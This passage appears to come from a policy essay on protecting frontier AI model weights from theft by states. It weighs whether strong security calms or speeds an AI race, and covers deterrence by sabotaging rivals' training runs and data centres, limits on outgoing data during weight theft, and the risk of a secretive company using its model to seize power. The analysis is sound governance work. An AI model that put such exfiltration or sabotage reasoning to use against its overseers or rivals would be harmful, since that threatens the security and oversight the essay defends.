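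Both countries would also have to keep out third parties. A thief who found American sites too difficult could try a Chinese one, so the United States would have an interest in how well China guarded its models. The United States has paid to secure a rival's sites before. After 1991 it spent heavily on locks, fences and record-keeping at nuclear sites in the former Soviet Union, because a terrorist group could use stolen material anywhere.

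American help in securing Chinese AI laboratories could make an agreement harder to verify. Spying might be one of the few ways for the United States to find out whether a Chinese laboratory was breaking the agreement, and better security would keep out American spies too. American engineers would also reveal something about their own defences by helping. A safer option would be for the two countries to share general designs, and for each to install and test its own equipment.

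### Ways to protect the group

A minimum security standard for joining is the most direct remedy, since it could bring the careless developer's risk down to the level of the others. The standard needs specific tests, because a company can easily claim a RAND security level that nobody has checked. Companies that fall short also need an incentive to meet it, or they will stay outside and continue at full speed. A government could offer them chips or contracts, or make the standard compulsory.

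Subsidies would help willing companies meet the standard, and by the earlier calculation the other members could afford them. But a company that expects its rivals to pay has a reason to put off its own spending. The group could reduce this problem by paying only after a company passes a test and ending the subsidies on a fixed date.

Members could also keep their best models at one shared, heavily guarded site. If that site had a 5 per cent risk of theft, the chance of at least one theft would fall from 26 per cent to 5 per cent, although a thief who got in could take all six models. The expected number of stolen models is 0.3 in both cases. When the models are similar, most of the harm comes from the first model stolen, so the shared site would be the better choice even if its fame attracted more thieves and tripled its risk to 15 per cent.

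The shared site works only if members keep no copies elsewhere. They would also have to trust their competitors' staff to work near their weights, so an independent operator might have to run the site. The site would not protect know-how.

If limits varied with each company's security, the group could slow down before every member was secure. A company with weak defences could hold only older or less capable models at first, and more capable ones as its security improved. In the example, the chance of losing one of the group's best models would fall from 46 to 23 per cent, because only five companies would hold one. The sixth would still have a 30 per cent chance of losing its weaker model.

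Such a limit gives a careless company a strong reason to improve its security, but also a reason to refuse to join. It is easiest to apply before the company trains a better model, because afterwards the company would have to delete the weights or hand them to a more secure member. The company could still use another member's model over the internet, as ordinary customers do. Its researchers and products could then keep up without the company holding weights that might be stolen.

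## Whether stronger security calms the race or speeds it up

Security against theft gives a leader time to slow down, but it may also give everyone a stronger reason to race, because a model that nobody can steal is a bigger prize for whoever builds it first. Rivals who can't see the model may also assume the worst. And the secrecy that protects a model from theft can leave the public and the other parties to an agreement uninformed.

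### A bigger prize

Suppose two countries are racing to build a powerful AI system. Each values being the only one with the system at *W* and being the only one without it at *L*. The loser has a chance *q* of stealing the winner's model, which would leave the two level. A country therefore gains (1 − *q*) × (*W* − *L*) on average by winning rather than losing. If better security cuts the chance of theft from 80 to 20 per cent, that gain quadruples.

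That can change a country's decision. Let *W* − *L* be 100 points, and suppose that racing at full speed raises a country's chance of winning by ten percentage points but adds a risk of disaster that takes away five points. With an 80 per cent chance of theft, racing gains the country only two points before subtracting the five for risk, so it doesn't race. With a 20 per cent chance, racing gains eight points, which outweighs the risk, so the country races.

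Frelinger and Mueller (2026) also write, in *The AGI Rideout Strategy for Reducing Strategic Risk and Promoting Stability*, that states may race because they expect an overwhelming and lasting advantage to go to whichever state first builds artificial general intelligence (AGI), roughly AI that matches people at most tasks.

So far, though, weak security doesn't seem to have held anyone back. Leading American developers have probably never been secure against states, and they have raced anyway. One participant in the online discussion that produced the two-company example suggested a likely reason, which is that companies build models mainly to make money. A company can still sell a model after a foreign intelligence agency has copied it. The size of the prize may matter more if governments start making the decisions, because they care more than companies do about being the only one with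 a powerful system.

A large, well-protected lead could also provoke conflict, which would be worse than a race. Bauschard cites a 2025 FP Analytics report, which warned that China might move against Taiwan, attack American interests or disrupt American AI projects if it believed American companies were close to AGI. If the American lead looked overwhelming, Beijing might think it had little time left to act.

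### What rivals can't see

The researcher who thought it almost impossible to protect weights from states also doubted that doing so would be good. The researcher thought the most stable arrangement is probably one in which the major powers can use each other's models.

In this argument, models are like nuclear warheads. Suppose two countries are equally advanced, but each thinks there is a 30 per cent chance that the other is well ahead. If falling behind would be terrible, each invests more to be safe, and the other notices and invests more too. If they could count each other's warheads, or examine each other's models, they would see that they were level and could stop increasing their investment.

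*Racing to Ruin* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026) models two companies that develop a technology at full speed until each decides to stop for good. The risk of a disaster that ends both companies' profits grows as the leading company advances. If each sees immediately when the other stops, both stop by a definite point, because the first to stop knows that its rival will see this and stop too. If each learns too slowly that the other has stopped, the first to stop falls behind while the danger keeps growing, so both may race until disaster is certain.

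When each company is only moderately confident that its rival would ever stop, being able to detect a stop sooner can tempt both to wait for the other to go first. If detection becomes faster still, stopping early makes sense again.

In *Cooperating against Catastrophe* (2026), the same economists assume that companies can change speed at any time but keep new models hidden for *L* months before releasing them. Safety work advances at a fraction *g* of the companies' top speed, and companies that pace themselves stay level with it. A company that cheats by secretly working at top speed can gain a lead of (1 − *g*) × *L* months. If *g* is one half and models stay hidden for six months, that lead is three months. When the risk of disaster is moderate, pacing lasts only if *L* is short enough. Companies race regardless of *L* when the risk is low, and can keep pacing regardless of *L* when the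 risk is high. Fudenberg and Koh suggest that embedded evaluators could shorten the delay by reporting on models before release.

Neither model includes theft. Both support letting rivals know how capable an AI system is, which an evaluator can report without giving anyone a copy. They are an argument against security only when it hides capabilities as well as weights. Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, drew a similar lesson from the first paper in *Import AI 468* (2026), where he writes that a slowdown would require companies to share information about their progress and would require tools to check that the information is true.

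### Replies to the case for shared access

Other participants proposed giving rivals limited access over the internet, so that they could test a model without holding its weights. The researcher agreed that this would bring many of the same benefits, but only if the rivals could be sure they were testing the developer's best model and that the developer hadn't deliberately weakened it. Greenblatt, another participant, replied that good enough checks should be possible with considerable effort, and that spies might provide such checks anyway.

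Another participant objected to the comparison with warheads. A country that steals a rival's model to examine it gains a copy of the model, whereas counting a rival's warheads adds nothing to its own arsenal. A model that automates AI research also helps to build its successor, while extra warheads do little to help a country build more. And once a country has several thousand warheads, more add very little. A country that stole a research model and chose not to build on it might soon fall far behind a rival that did.

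The researcher agreed that spreading such a model to more of the world's computing power would be "very scary", but expected compute to matter more than weights, which would make the situation more like the nuclear one. Shared access therefore looks safest for models that can't do much research, because sharing one that can might start a sprint between two newly equal countries.

### When strong security arrives

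Greenblatt thinks the US government will probably step in at some point, so the real choice is when developers become secure against theft by states. In the example described earlier, China steals a model that speeds up research tenfold, and the US government secures the developer only afterwards.

The table applies this to the leader that is ten months from a dangerous level of capability, is nine months ahead of an equally fast rival, and keeps three months in reserve.

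| Security against states | Rival's position | Leader's usable lead | Value of getting ahead |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weak throughout | Level after a theft | −3 months | Low, because the rival can steal again |
| Strong before any theft | 9 months behind | 6 months | High |
| Strong only after a theft | Level | −3 months | High |

Late security combines the disadvantages of the other two options. The rivals have the same model, whichever gets ahead next can keep its gains, and neither can see what the other is building. If the government will eventually secure the developers, leaving today's models exposed gives up the lead without calming the race for long. The case for shared access is stronger if, as the researcher expected, nobody can ever stop states from stealing models.

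### Deterrence by sabotage

One well-known proposal relies on great powers being able to break into each other's AI projects. *Superintelligence Strategy* (Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang, 2025) argues that any great power would sabotage a rival's project before letting the rival use superintelligence to dominate it. The paper calls this *mutual assured AI malfunction*, or MAIM, after the Cold War doctrine of mutual assured destruction.

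Sabotage would escalate in steps. A state would begin by spying on a rival's projects, and could then secretly interfere with training runs. If that failed, it could openly attack data centres with cyberweapons and, as a last resort, with missiles. Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang say they are describing a situation that may soon exist, and are not calling for attacks. To make that situation more stable, they want states to explain what would provoke them, to allow inspections and to avoid hardening data centres against sabotage.

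Under this proposal, a leader slows down even without a secure lead, because its rivals would wreck a project that went too fast.

Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang still want developers to guard weights against terrorists and insiders. A terrorist group could use a stolen model in an attack and has no large data centre for others to threaten. But they consider security against a superpower "implausible" and recommend a medium level. *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* (2025) describes the same requirement for security that is strong enough to keep models from non-state groups but weak enough for countries to see and sabotage each other's projects. That is about SL3 on RAND's scale, close to the level that the disputed reviews of December 2026 gave OpenAI and Anthropic.

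Delaney writes in *Crucial considerations in ASI deterrence* that someone who prefers deterrence to an American race might choose not to pursue SL5, because rivals could then see more and rely on cyberattacks, and would be less likely to fire missiles. Delaney adds that if China can keep stealing weights, the United States may never get far enough ahead for China to feel it has to attack. Even with the same models, China might remain behind because it is short of chips.

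A spy could learn how capable a model is without being able to steal it. A summary of the model's test results takes up a few kilobytes, while its weights take up terabytes, so a strict limit on outgoing data could stop the theft of the weights but still let the summary through. But a spy with deep enough access to sabotage a training run might also find some other way to take the weights.

### Objections to deterrence

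Critics doubt that countries can see each other's progress well enough. In *Superintelligence Deterrence Has an Observability Problem* (AI Frontiers, 2025), Jason Ross Arnold points out that spies can count chips and data centres but may miss a better algorithm. DeepSeek's R1, for example, surprised senior American officials in January 2025. A country might sabotage a harmless project by mistake, or miss a dangerous one until it is too late. Arnold adds that spying to follow a rival's progress is hard to distinguish from stealing secrets to overtake that rival.

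Hendrycks and Khoja (2025), in *AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option*, reply that poor information makes any race to superintelligence dangerous, with or without a policy of deterrence. They expect inspections and other checks to supplement spying over time. They also warn that a country with a weak AI programme, such as Russia, might prefer war if it lost hope of disrupting its rivals' projects or stealing their best models.

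Another objection is that the threat of sabotage may not deter anyone. Rehman, Mueller and Mazarr argue in *Seeking stability in the competition for AI advantage* (2025) that a country that stops its programme loses about as much as one whose programme is sabotaged, so it might as well continue. Hendrycks and Khoja answer that the threat would still slow such a country down, because it would have to spend heavily on protection. They add that a country that protected its projects and refused to negotiate would reveal its hostile intentions.

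This last reply is a problem for anyone who wants to secure models first and then slow down. From outside, a developer strengthening its defences to prepare for a pause looks just like one preparing to race. A developer that plans to pause could reduce the risk of being misread by guarding the weights and letting inspectors into the rest of the project.

Critics also worry about timing. David Abecassis argues that once AI fully automates its own development, it could reach superintelligence within days or weeks, before anyone could respond. Hendrycks and Khoja say that most projections put that transition at months to years, and that countries could agree to act at an earlier stage. *Against racing to AGI* (2025) points out that deterrence works only if the people who matter already believe in it. It also says that years of deterrence could make AI more dangerous, because countries would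 want systems that strongly favour their own side and police its rivals.

Delaney estimates about a 25 per cent chance that this kind of deterrence will delay AI by at least six months. He gets this by multiplying three estimates: a 70 per cent chance that China expects an American superintelligence to leave it powerless, a 60 per cent chance that it then carries out effective sabotage, and a 60 per cent chance that the United States backs down. These are one person's judgements, and a developer could hardly plan a pause around a 25 per cent chance.

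Some specialists at RAND would rather make losing the race less disastrous. Frelinger and Mueller want to deter conflict by making the United States more resilient. Mazarr's *Promoting Stability on the Path to Superintelligence* proposes mutual restraint, reassurance and resilience instead of threats of preventive war. In the formula above, resilience reduces *W* − *L*, so it could make racing less attractive without leaving any model weights open to theft.

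### Secrecy and concentrated power

Under strict security, very few people may know what the most capable model can do. That makes it easier for a company's leaders, or officials working with them, to use the model to seize power before anyone else finds out. A participant in the online discussion feared this more than an open race. If the public learned promptly that a company had automated most of its research, it would put enormous pressure on the company to make safety commitments and share its power.

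Another participant thought such publicity could increase international tension and attract thieves. This person preferred that government inspectors work permanently inside AI companies and that details of the companies' progress stay classified. This arrangement would restrain a company, but it would offer little protection if the government itself misused the model.

Weak security is a poor remedy for concentrated power. If a foreign intelligence agency steals a model, the developer loses its monopoly, but another secretive organisation holds the second copy. The public still can't use the model and may not know that it exists.

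A better remedy is to let inspectors test the developer's best model without copying its weights, and publish what the model can do. Records of the developer's compute would help them check that it hadn't hidden a better model. If the inspectors came from several organisations or countries, no single government could keep their findings secret.

### When security lengthens a slowdown

The effect of strong security depends on how the leader uses its protected lead and how its rivals respond.

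| | Security lengthens a slowdown if | Security shortens a slowdown if |
|---|---|---|
| Leader's plans | It spends its lead on safety | It uses the time to get further ahead |
| Timing | Defences are ready before a serious theft | They arrive after one |
| Visibility | Outsiders can check what the leader has built | Rivals and the public have to guess |
| Rival's response | It negotiates or works only a little faster | It works much faster, or attacks |

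In the example, the leader has a usable lead of six months if its weights are secure. If its security is weak and there is a 50 per cent chance of theft today, the usable lead averages one and a half months. The rival would have to work about 30 per cent faster to cancel the benefit of security, and 90 per cent faster to leave the leader as badly off as a theft would.

As a rough rule, research speed rises with the square root of compute, so working 30 per cent faster takes about 70 per cent more compute. On the earlier estimates, pooling China's chips in one national project might make its leading project 12 to 27 per cent faster. Even if strong American security provoked China to pool its chips, the leading American project would probably still have more time to slow down than it would with weak security.
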